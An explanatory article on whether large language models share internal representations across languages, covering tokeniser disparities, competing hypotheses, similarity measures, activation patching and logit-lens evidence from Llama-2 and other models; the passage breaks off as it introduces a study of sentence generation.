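# Do large language models represent meaning independently of language? Evidence from translated and mixed-language prompts

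## The question, and how a model turns text into internal states

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, and they answer in dozens of languages even though English usually dominates their training text. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that English made up 89.7 percent of the training text for Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Llama-2 can also handle German and Chinese, which made up only 0.17 percent and 0.13 percent of that text.

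Suppose someone asks a large language model for the opposite of "small", then asks the same thing in French about "petit" and in Chinese about 小. The model answers "large", "grand" and 大. The English and French prompts have hardly a word in common, and the Chinese prompt uses a different script. The three computations might share nothing except the program that runs them, they might all pass through English, or they might meet partway through at an internal state that represents smallness and belongs to no one language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses this example for Claude, the company's own model, and asks whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or whether all languages share a common core. The three correct answers are consistent with any of these accounts, so researchers have to examine the model's internal states,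 which are long lists of numbers.

### From text to numbers and back

A component called the tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary: whole words where the word is common, fragments where it is not. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 of them. For every token the model looks up a list of numbers that it learned in training, 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. This list then passes through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest model, 80 in the largest), and each layer computes an adjustment and adds it on. With $h_\ell(i)$ for the list at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, the step that Wendler's group describes is

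$$h_\ell(i) = h_{\ell-1}(i) + f_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1}(1), \dots, h_{\ell-1}(i)\big)$$

The list $h_\ell(i)$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. Most of the evidence about multilingual models comes from measuring hidden states or from experiments that alter them.

The function $f_\ell$ has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the state at each position on its own. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the MLPs often retrieve facts. As the formula shows, a token's state can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. This matters when comparing languages because their word order can differ. In "the opposite of small", the word "small" comes after "opposite", so its hidden state can already combine the two. In the Chinese question, 小的反义词, "small" comes first, so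 the model has to combine them at a later token. Researchers therefore often compare the state of the last token, the only one with access to the whole prompt.

Since layers only ever add, the hidden state at any depth equals the original lookup plus everything the layers have written since. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the survey by Barez and colleagues gives the sum as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

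Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It has the same length at every layer, so an experimenter can copy a state from one prompt into another, or treat a middle layer as though it were the last.

At the end the model turns the last token's state back into words. It multiplies the state by a matrix $U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token $t$ a score $z_t$. An operation called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

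$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

A token scores high when the hidden state points the same way as the token's row. For the French prompt, "grand" has to score higher than "large", though both words express the right idea. The final state must therefore specify a language as well as a concept. The initial lookup is also tied to a language, or at least to a spelling. Researchers disagree about what happens in the layers in between.

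### Unequal tokens

Tokenisers put some languages at a disadvantage by splitting their text into more tokens. Sequences that are frequent in the sample text used to build the vocabulary become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces, down to single bytes for scripts that the sample barely covers. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured this effect for 20 African languages using parallel texts, which carry the same content in every language. On the tokeniser that GPT-5 uses, the median language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. Amharic needed 7.4 times as many, and Bambara in the N'Ko script 8.9 times. Counting per word overstates the gap for languages like Kinyarwanda, in which one word can express what takes several in English. Because price and processing time depend on the number of tokens, users of these languages pay more and wait longer for the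 same content. At worst, they can fit only 11 percent as much text into the model's context window, the amount it can take in at once.

Script alone can change how many tokens a text becomes. *The Script Tax* (2026) compares the same linguistic content in two orthographies. Token sequences were about 3.4 times as long in one orthography as in the other, and the models processed that version 16.5 times more slowly.

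A word split into six fragments starts without a single hidden state of its own, so the early layers have to assemble one. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) saw this in small models they trained on five languages. Their tokeniser gave each language equal weight but still often broke Arabic words into small fragments, and the layers up to the third largely put them back together. So when an early-layer state for an Arabic sentence differs from its English counterpart, the difference may come from spelling and have little to do with meaning.

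Fragmentation may also make answers worse, but the evidence for this is less clear. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that, across ten models and 16 African languages, accuracy was lower when words were split into more tokens. The number of tokens per word accounted for up to 52 percent of the variation in accuracy in some cases but little in others, and the link was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons. Badly fragmented languages also tend to have little text available for training, and the correlation cannot separate the effects of the two.

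### Three hypotheses

The separate-machinery hypothesis holds that a model keeps its languages apart from input to output. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* as the rival to their own view. In their description, the model divides the space of possible hidden states into disjoint regions, one per kind of input, and works in each separately. Separate machinery could be worthwhile even for a language with a small share of the training data. Chinese made up only 0.13 percent of Llama-2's two trillion training tokens, but that is still 2.6 billion tokens. If the hypothesis holds, the state of a French sentence should be no closer to that of its Chinese translation than to that of any other Chinese sentence, and a state copied from a French prompt into a Chinese one should be useless there. The model should also be unable to recall in Chinese a fact that appeared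 only in its French training text.

Under the pivot hypothesis, a model uses English as a go-between, or pivot language. It translates a foreign prompt into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back. Many people take this for granted. Wendler and colleagues, for example, quote a 2023 news item according to which the machine thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment. The hypothesis is somewhat plausible because translating a prompt into English before asking can improve the answer, and a model might have learned to do the same. If so, its middle-layer states should read as English words. The pivot should also depend on the training text, so a model trained mostly on Chinese should go through Chinese. Taken strictly, the hypothesis also implies that anything English words do not express should be lost, such as whether a French speaker said "tu"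 or "vous".

According to the third hypothesis, the middle layers contain a language-neutral concept space, a region where the same meaning has the same representation whatever language expressed it. Early layers lead from a particular language into this region, and late layers lead out of it again. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, give an example of what such independence could look like mathematically. The state for a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ would be a sum,

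$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

with the two terms in subspaces at right angles to each other. Changing $z_\ell$ would then switch the language and leave the concept alone. Their alternative is entanglement: the model has a French BOOK and a Chinese BOOK and needs a separate mapping for each pair of languages.

The pivot and the concept space are hard to tell apart. Wendler and colleagues favor an intermediate view, in which the concept space lies closer to English than to other languages because the model was trained on so much English. The word nearest to a state in such a space will often be English, even if the model never translated anything. Both hypotheses therefore predict an English readout from the middle layers. Each hypothesis could also hold in some cases and not others. Anthropic claims only that Claude "sometimes" works in a space common to several languages, and a model could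 well process nouns one way and grammar another.

The question is older than LLMs. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, from 2013 on, researchers computed word vectors for one language at a time and found that something close to a rotation mapped one language's vectors onto another's, accurately enough to produce a bilingual dictionary. Multilingual encoders such as mBERT (2018) followed. They represent text as vectors but do not write replies. Researchers who trained an encoder for a task in one language found that it could often do the task in others. Some attributed this to word fragments the languages shared, while others attributed it to similar statistics in the texts or to the use of one set of parameters for all the languages. Several studies found that these encoders had language-specific early layers followed by a more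 language-neutral region, the pattern that later work looked for in LLMs.

### Two senses of "independent of language"

The claim that a model represents meaning independently of language can mean that the representation does not depend on which language the prompt uses, or that it does not depend on language at all. Nearly all the experiments test the first, weaker claim, because they compare one language with another, such as French with Chinese or Hindi with English. Wu and colleagues go somewhat further and include arithmetic, code, images and audio, but models that take images or sound are usually built on a text model.

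On the stronger claim, an argument by the philosopher Daniel Rothschild points the other way. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) observes that only AI systems with extensive training on natural language reason well across many subjects, such as causes, numbers and other people's aims. Systems trained on video or games are good only at narrow tasks. His explanation is that language compresses information by leaving out irrelevant detail, which makes general inference computationally feasible. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million, most of them irrelevant to anything one might want to infer.

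This contradicts Jerry Fodor's view that people think in an inborn inner code, a "language of thought", which ordinary language puts into words. Rothschild takes LLMs to show that a system can learn to reason without having such a code first. He disagrees less with Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who hold that language is mainly a tool for communication and that no tested form of thought requires it. He can accept the second claim, because he argues only that language makes some inferences much easier. He says that a video-prediction or game-playing system with no language training would refute his view if it reasoned well in general. In a note from May 2026, he grants that "world models", some of which learn from video, would now call for discussion. In the same note, he counts reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, as support for his view.

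Rothschild's argument is about what a system has to learn from, and it leaves open what format the hidden states take afterwards. A model could be neutral between languages, with the same hidden state for "small", "petit" and 小, and still have learned everything it knows about smallness from text. Evidence for a language-neutral concept space therefore doesn't count against his argument, and the argument gives no reason to expect a pivot through English.

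### Four standards of evidence

Even on the weaker claim, studies differ in what they count as sharing. The easiest standard to apply is similarity. Researchers usually measure it as cosine similarity, which runs from -1 to 1 and gives how closely two hidden states point in the same direction. A high value means little by itself, so Wu and colleagues require a comparison. For a sentence $s$, its translation $s'$ and an unrelated sentence $u$ in the language of the translation, they ask whether

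$$\text{sim}(h(s), h(s')) > \text{sim}(h(s), h(u))$$

Another standard is decodability, or whether some procedure can read the meaning, or the language, off a hidden state. The procedure may be a probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states, or the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, point out that a state may lie in the region typical of one language and yet decode as another.

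A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from its internal states. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a toy network that takes three numbers and computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. The output step reads only the sum of all three. Given 3, 4 and 5, the network computes 7, 12 and 5, and outputs 12. A probe can recover the 7 perfectly, but replacing it with any other number would not change the output. Similarly, a probe that detects French in a middle layer does not establish that later layers use that information. Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping certain middle-layer states changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the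 count from them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly recommends using probes to suggest hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

The usual intervention is activation patching, which tests whether states are interchangeable. Researchers copy a hidden state from one prompt's processing into another's and observe how the output changes. If a state from a French prompt about books makes a model processing a Chinese prompt about lemons write the Chinese word for "book", then the later layers can use that state regardless of which language it came from. States can fail this test badly even when they form similar patterns. Zhou and colleagues compared models that had each learned from a single language and so shared no machinery. If two English sentences had similar states in one model, their translations tended to have similar states in another. But when the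 researchers took a sentence's state from one model and looked for the nearest state in another, they found the sentence's translation 0.2 percent of the time. After they rotated the whole space to fit, they found it 88.7 percent of the time. Unrotated states also failed when patched into the other model. A similar overall pattern therefore cannot rule out separate machinery, because these models had similar patterns without sharing any.

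The last standard, equal behaviour, requires the model to give the same answer in every language. Users care about this one, and it neither follows from the other standards nor implies them. A model might form an interchangeable state for an Amharic question and still get the answer wrong, because its last layers have to produce the answer in many fragments and any of them can be wrong. Conversely, a model could answer correctly in two languages because separate machinery for each had learned that Paris is the capital of France. In practice, the standards do tend to go together. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) reports that, in two Qwen3 models, language pairs with more similar answers to multiple-choice questions also had more similar hidden states. The measurements covered only some of the layers, and they do not establish that the similar states caused the similar answers.

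## How similar the internal states of translated sentences are

For hidden states $a$ and $b$ with $d$ coordinates each, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} b_k^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two internal states divided by their lengths. It depends only on the states' directions and is 0 when they are at right angles. It is often close to 1 for any two sentences, related or not, so computing it at every layer for a sentence and its translation doesn't directly show how much the two have in common.

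### The component that all states share

Hidden states at a given layer point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, because each contains a large component that has little to do with the particular text. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found that the average cosine between randomly chosen hidden states ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 in six representative models. A cosine of 0.95 between an English sentence and its Chinese translation may therefore be no higher than chance.

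A component common to all hidden states can make sentences with different meanings look similar. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates: one that is 10 for every sentence, one for language (1 for English, -1 for Chinese) and one for topic (2 for science, -2 for cooking). An English science sentence is (10, 1, 2) and its Chinese translation is (10, -1, 2). The products of their matching coordinates sum to 100 - 1 + 4 = 103, and each vector has a squared length of 105, so their cosine is 103/105, or 0.98. An English cooking sentence is (10, 1, -2), and its cosine with the English science sentence is 97/105, or 0.92. Both cosines are close to 1 because the first coordinate contributes 100 to each sum.

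The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting the mean of all the states at that layer before computing the cosine. With four sentences, covering two topics in two languages, the mean is (10, 0, 0). After centring, the science sentences become (0, 1, 2) and (0, -1, 2), with a cosine of 3/5, and the two English sentences have a cosine of -3/5.

| Pair | Raw cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|
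| Same topic, different language | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| Same language, different topic | 0.92 | -0.6 |
| Both different | 0.90 | -1 |

A centred cosine depends on which other sentences are in the set. Centred states always sum to zero, so if $n$ of them have the same length, their pairwise cosines must average $-1/(n-1)$, which is -1/3 in the example. A centred value of 0.6 therefore means that two sentences are much more alike than the typical pair in this set.

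Centring does not remove every distortion. Many studies represent a sentence by the average of its tokens' states, and Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, point out that such averages look more alike the longer the sentences are. They treat each token's state as a common vector $\mu$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Averaging preserves $\mu$ and cancels much of the noise, so a long text ends up closer to $\mu$, and thus closer to every other text. For texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is about

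$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c/m}\;\sqrt{1 + c/n}}, \qquad c = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

They checked this on random vectors with $c$ at about 41, for which the formula gives a cosine of 0.71 between two texts of 100 tokens each. Lengthening one text to 333 tokens raises the cosine to 0.79, even though the vectors have no meaning. In the model Mistral-7B, the ratio of sentence lengths accounted for 23 percent of the variation in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33 percent for German translations. Because tokenisers split languages so unevenly, length differences can distort any comparison across languages that relies on averaged states.

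Mitra and Kumar recommend a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far items that are similar in one set of states are also similar in another. With CKA, the length effect nearly disappeared, and English and its translations scored 0.9997 out of 1. They conclude that convergence between languages is real and that only the special position of English was an artefact. The near-perfect score is weak evidence, though, because they compared only positions where the same token occurs in both sentences. Holmström and colleagues also found that CKA barely distinguishes models. The score was 0.58 for OPT-6.7B, which was trained almost entirely on English, and 0.63 for Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 119 languages and dialects.

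### Eight topics in eight languages

A comparison that varies both language and content avoids some of these problems, because every pair of sentences contains the common component. David Noel Ng (2026), in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, made this comparison in the open models Qwen3.5-27B, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B. Ng wrote one sentence on each of eight topics, including photosynthesis, soup, contract law and relay races, and put each into English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Russian and Hindi. The 64 sentences form 2,016 pairs, of which 224 share only their content, 224 share only their language, and 1,568 share neither.

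All four models showed the same sequence. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, sentences in the same language were the most similar up to about layer 5. Between roughly layers 10 and 45, translations were the most similar, so a Hindi sentence about photosynthesis was closer to its Japanese translation than to a Hindi sentence about soup. In the later layers, sentences in the same language were again the most similar. Ng concludes that language identity "has almost vanished" in the middle layers and that these models separate thought from language.

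Ng's average similarities for Qwen3.5-27B support that conclusion much less than the curves do. They are 0.902 for pairs with the same content in different languages, 0.891 for pairs with the same language but different content, and 0.829 for pairs that differ in both. Compared with pairs that differ in both, sharing content adds 0.073 and sharing language adds 0.062, about 85 percent as much. The averages appear to cover all layers, including the early and late ones where language dominates, so the middle layers alone should support Ng's conclusion more strongly. Even so, these averages are not evidence that language has almost vanished.

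Ng describes the averages as centred, but they are probably raw. The cosines of 64 centred states of similar length should average -1/63, or about -0.02. His three figures, weighted by the number of pairs, average 0.844, which centred states could reach only if a few sentences lay extremely far from the rest. In an earlier test with four sentences, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng reported 0.920, 0.882 and 0.835 for the same three kinds of pair and presented them as raw values. If the later figures are raw too, the component common to all the states has brought the three averages closer together, and the gap of 0.011 is weak evidence, in either direction, of how far apart content and language are.

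The sample is also small. Its 2,016 pairs cover only eight pieces of content, which are very different from one another. A harder test would include sentences that make different claims about photosynthesis. Two such sentences in the same language might well have more similar internal states than a sentence and its translation. Ng calls the experiment a proof of concept and concedes that photosynthesis translates easily, unlike "Schadenfreude" or the markers Quechua speakers use to show how they know something.

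Ng plotted the sentences along the two directions in which their internal states vary most, a technique called principal component analysis. The points clustered by language in early layers, by topic in middle layers and by language again at the end. Information about language may still be present in the middle layers, in directions the plot omits. Holmström and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, two directions held 98 percent of the variance at the layer where the languages mixed most. They then trained probes to identify the language and found that this information had largely moved into the other directions.

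Ng also considers whether the models converge only because their training text contains translated documents, which would reward them for representing both versions alike. To test this, he wrote 12 formulas, such as the one for kinetic energy, as English sentences, as Python functions with single-letter variables, and in the typesetting language LaTeX. In the early layers of MiniMax M2.5, format affected the internal states far more than topic did. Topic had a slightly larger effect only between about layers 27 and 33 of 62, and format clearly dominated again after layer 52. So the convergence extends beyond ordinary language, but it is much weaker there. The test also doesn't fully answer the objection, since textbooks print formulas next to explanations and programmers comment their code.

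### Translations, code and images

Wu and colleagues used far more sentences, 5,260 in English with professional Chinese translations. They compared the states of the last token, which avoids the problem with averaging. For each layer, they subtracted the average similarity of pairs that did not match from the similarity of each translated pair. Translated pairs were more similar than unmatched pairs in all four models, most clearly in the middle layers. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, and Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese. BLOOM was trained on a fairly balanced mixture and showed the same pattern, so convergence does not require a dominant language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports the same middle-layer gap between matched and unmatched sentences, both for hidden states and for which units inside the model were active.

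Translations can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their overall meaning. Both versions may contain the same name or number, and a model that only collected a sentence's words, ignoring their order, would still place the two close together. Wu and colleagues tested for this using English sentences and formulas that express their logical structure. The formula for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" names Eleanor as the seller, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the thing sold. For 2,233 such sentences, the researchers swapped the two names in the formula, which kept all the words but made the meaning wrong. The sentence was still more similar to the correct formula than to the altered one, even when they shuffled the order of the formula's parts. BLOOM did little better than chance, but the other models evidently represented who did what to whom, at least in English. Wu and colleagues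 did not run the same control on the Chinese translations.

They could not find exact translations for code, so they looked for the English words closest to the model's middle-layer states, as they did for Chinese text. After commas in Python lists (6,923 places in their data), Llama-2's middle layers scored the word "and" higher than the token that actually came next. An English speaker would continue a list with "and", but it would be an error in Python. Inside the brackets of a function call, the middle layers were closer to the name of the expected argument, such as "start", than to the number or variable the programmer had written. The final layers then switched to the correct Python.

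Wu and colleagues also compared matched and mismatched pairs of images and captions. They gave 1,000 photographs and their captions to LLaVA and Chameleon, two models that accept both pictures and text. Matched pairs had more similar states than mismatched ones, although no part of the training had explicitly rewarded such similarity. They also showed LLaVA plain squares of red, green, blue or black. At the best layers, the word closest to the state of an image patch was the name of its colour in just over 20 percent of cases. That is far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but some other word was closest most of the time. Recordings of sounds and their labels, such as "duck quacking", gave a similar result in a model for audio.

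These comparisons make it unlikely that models have fully separate machinery for each language. They are much weaker evidence on whether models use a language-neutral concept space or pivot through English. If a model translated French and Chinese into English internally, the French and Chinese versions of a sentence would also have similar states. Ng argues against an English pivot by pointing out that Qwen and GLM, which come from Chinese companies and learned from a lot of Chinese text, show the same three phases. But a model could have these phases whichever language was at the centre, and Ng has not yet measured how far each language is from the centre.

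### Convergence between separate models, and between brains

Zhou and colleagues found similar patterns even in models with no language in common. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of BERT, an encoder of the same design as mBERT. One was trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French. They gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language and matched up 1,649 sentences. Because separately trained models arrange their coordinates arbitrarily, the researchers used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best fitted one model's states to another's. They then correlated the rotated states with the other model's states on the remaining half.

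The correlation was 0.054 at the first layer, rose to 0.154 in the later middle layers and fell to 0.116 at the last. These values exclude the similarity also found in untrained networks, which reflects simple regularities like word order and frequency. They are small, but they follow the same rise and fall that Wu and Ng found inside single multilingual models. mBERT, which was trained on 100 languages, needed no rotation, and its similarity peaked at the eighth of its 12 layers.

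Zada and colleagues then used an existing dataset in which 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French had listened to the book in their own language while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, recorded their brain activity. For each listener, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted activity at every point in the brain from the states of the BERT model for that person's language. They fitted it on eight sections of the book and tested it on the ninth. A regression fitted to an English listener also predicted the activity of French and Chinese listeners at the same point in the story, across much the same regions and only slightly less accurately than for other English listeners. The difference in accuracy was significant mainly in areas that process the sounds of speech.

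This test used the English model's states as input even when predicting a French speaker's brain activity. The result therefore mostly shows that people's brains respond alike to the same content, and that a language model's states capture part of what they respond to. The evidence that models converge comes from the correlations between the BERTs. Zada's group suggests that models converge because speakers of all languages live in the same world, with parents, children and meals, and write about it. They also note that they used a single children's book, translated by professionals whose job was to preserve the meaning, which may make languages look more alike than they are.

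Like Zhou's models, the BERTs developed similar states without sharing any components. In a multilingual model, the languages also line up without a rotation, but the alignment is still incomplete. Zada and colleagues ran machine translations of the story through mBERT, for a total of 58 languages, and compared the states at its middle layer. The languages grouped by family, with Germanic, Romance and Balto-Slavic clusters, which would not happen if the layer were strictly language-neutral. The closer a language's states were to the English ones, the better they predicted the brain responses of English listeners.

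### How a second language shifts English concepts

Learning Chinese might change how a model represents "wedding dress", even if the model represents the phrase and its Chinese translation identically. In much English-language writing a wedding dress is white, while in Chinese tradition it is often red. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested for such effects by training 40 small models of 310 million parameters with the same design, tokeniser and training recipe. Some learned only English, and the others learned English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

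They used 3,000 common English words to rotate each English-only model onto a bilingual one. Then they took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each fell along 50 contrasts, such as red against white or individualism against collectivism. With $x_w$ for the state of concept $w$ and $u$ for the direction from one end of a contrast to the other, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is

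$$D = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{w} \left| \langle x_w^a, u^a \rangle - \langle x_w^b, u^b \rangle \right|$$

Two English-only models that start from different random numbers also differ somewhat, so the researchers subtracted that amount. A result above zero therefore means the difference is larger than ordinary variation between training runs.

A bilingual model differs from an English-only one in several ways besides knowing another language, and Mukherjee and colleagues used four comparisons to account for these differences. When both models had trained on the same amount of English, the median excess was 0.16 with shared English documents and 0.18 with different ones. When both had trained for the same total number of steps, which gave the bilingual model only half as much English, the excess was 0.53 with shared documents and 0.32 with different ones. It was above zero for all eight languages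 in every comparison. On average it was largest in the middle layers, where translations are also most similar. The same concept could also move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on which language the model had learned.

The size of the shift is unclear because $D$ has no natural scale. The researchers also compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours in the two models, where the excess was only 0.015 in the layers that process context, smaller than the 0.029 in the initial lookup. So a concept seems to move along particular contrasts while keeping mostly the same neighbours. Each bilingual model had a single training run, and the researchers did not check whether the shifts change what a model writes.

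A shift in a model's English concepts when it learns Chinese is what one would expect if the two languages share representations, because those representations then have to serve both. If the model handled the languages with separate machinery, learning Chinese should leave its English concepts roughly where they were, unless the languages competed for the same parameters. The finding does count against the idea that every model learns the same universal concepts regardless of its training data. All the languages in one model can share a set of concepts that still depends on which languages those are.

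### Whether the model uses what is shared

Later layers may not use what makes two states similar, just as they may not use information that can be decoded from a state. In the worked example, every cosine would be the same even if the next layer used only the language coordinate and not the topic.

An indirect test is whether models with more similar states across languages are also better at carrying a skill from one language to another. Holmström and colleagues trained 21 models on five tasks in English and tested them in up to nine other languages. They compared the results with four measures of how much the models' internal states are shared across languages. The measure that matched the results best was interlingual local overlap (ILO), which is how often the five nearest neighbours of each token's state include tokens from other languages. Ranking the models by ILO gave nearly the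 same order as ranking them by their scores in the other languages, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and the relationship remained after controlling for model size and model family.

| Model | Average cosine of random states | CKA | ILO | Score in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
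| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The correlation makes it more plausible that the overlap matters, but better training could produce both the overlap and the scores. ILO also measures only which language a neighbour comes from, not whether it means the same thing.

Ng gives a different reason to think that models use the shared representation. Running a block of middle layers twice improved Qwen3.5-27B on arithmetic and on questions about emotions, and the blocks that helped were in the region where content affects the internal states more than language does. He reasons that a layer can take its own output as input only if both are in the same language-neutral format. He may be right, but repeating the layers also repeats any language-specific processing in them, so the improvement can't be attributed to the shared representation alone.

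Wu and colleagues changed the states directly. They added the difference between Llama-3's middle-layer states for "Good" and "Bad" while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as using the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words, usually with little loss of fluency. In up to 67 percent of 159 Python cases, a vector built from the words "start" and "end" made Llama-2 write a call with two arguments instead of one. They also replaced Chameleon's states for one coloured area of an image with a vector for the English name of another colour. At the best layers, the model then named the new colour in more than 80 percent of 48 cases. For a trial to count, it also had to name a second colour in the picture correctly, so repeating the inserted word was not enough.

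So the later layers respond to directions that come from English, even when the input is Spanish, Python or a picture. But good versus bad is a very coarse distinction, and a model could share it across languages while representing finer meanings separately in each one. The success rates for code also depended on how much the researchers scaled the added vector, and a large enough vector can put a model into states that no ordinary text would produce.

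## Whether the middle layers can be read as English

Similar states could result from either a shared concept space or a pivot through English. Reading words off the middle layers seems to be a more direct test for a pivot.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The usual tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. Researchers take the last token's state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, rescale it as the model would rescale a final state, and put it through the usual output step with the matrix $U$:

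$$P_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The most probable word at a given layer is the one the model would produce if the remaining layers did nothing. Finding this word at every layer gives a series of words that ends with the model's actual answer.

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. In early layers this often fails, and the readout is gibberish. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first learns a correction for each layer. This consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that turn the layer's state into the best available guess at the final state:

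$$P_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The tuned lens's correction can hide English in the middle layers. Suppose a middle layer holds the English word "flower" before the model outputs the Chinese 花. The tuned lens is trained to predict 花, so it learns to translate, and "flower" doesn't appear in the readout. Wendler and colleagues used the plain logit lens for this reason.

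### English words inside Llama-2

Experiments on Llama-2 started the current debate. The researchers needed prompts whose next word was obvious and belonged to only one language. This ruled out tokens like "an", which is common in English, French and German. Chinese worked well because many of its words are single tokens. They found 139 Chinese words that were single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and had single-token English translations. They also made shorter lists for German, French and Russian, leaving out words that start with the same token as their English translations.

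In the translation task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. In the repetition task, the model repeated a word. In the cloze task, it filled a gap in a sentence, for example with the word for "ball" in a sentence about what people use to play soccer and basketball. The Chinese versions of these prompts contained no English, so an English word in the readout could not have been copied from the prompt.

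In the largest Llama-2, which has 80 layers, the translation readouts went through three phases. Up to layer 40 they were close to random. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, was about 14 bits, compared with 15 for an even spread over all 32,000 tokens. Between layers 41 and 70 the entropy fell to one or two bits, and the English word was the most probable. For example, "flower" ranked first when the prompt contained only the French "fleur" and asked for the Chinese 花. In the last ten layers the Chinese word became the most probable. The phases came in the same order in the smaller models and in the cloze task.

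The repetition task was a partial exception. The probability of the Chinese words rose together with that of their English translations, while in the other three languages English still came first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenisation explains the difference. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French words, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian. The detour through English seems weaker where a language has its own token for the word.

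Wendler and colleagues favour the explanation that Llama-2 uses a concept space closer to English than to other languages, rather than translating French into English and then English into Chinese. This would make English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". Their reason is that the lens reads only a small part of the state. They measured how far a state points in the directions that output words occupy, relative to a typical output word. The result was about 20 percent until layer 70 and rose to 30 percent as Chinese replaced English in the readout. The rest of the state has no effect on the readout, but later layers can use it, for instance to keep track of which language to answer in.

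Their paper illustrates this with a three-dimensional sketch, which can be worked through with made-up numbers. Let the first coordinate stand for the concept of a flower, the second for the language of the output word (positive for English, negative for Chinese) and the third for the language of the prompt, which does not affect any output word's score. Suppose the row of $U$ for "flower" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the row for 花 is (0.6, -0.8, 0). The English row has the larger concept coordinate because the concept appeared mostly in English in the training data. A middle-layer state of (10, 0, 20) then gives "flower" a score of 8 and 花 a score of 6. If these were the only two tokens, the logit lens would give "flower" a probability of 88 percent, even though the state's output-language coordinate is zero. The model can still produce the Chinese word without ever translating anything into English,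 because the last layers only have to push that coordinate below about -1.4.

### Content words and grammatical words

Each of Wendler's tasks has one correct answer of one word, usually a noun. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied models writing whole sentences and reached a conclusion closer to the pivot hypothesis. They gave Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Gemma-2-27B and Aya-23-35B openings in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Aya's training text covered 23 languages, while Gemma's was mainly English.

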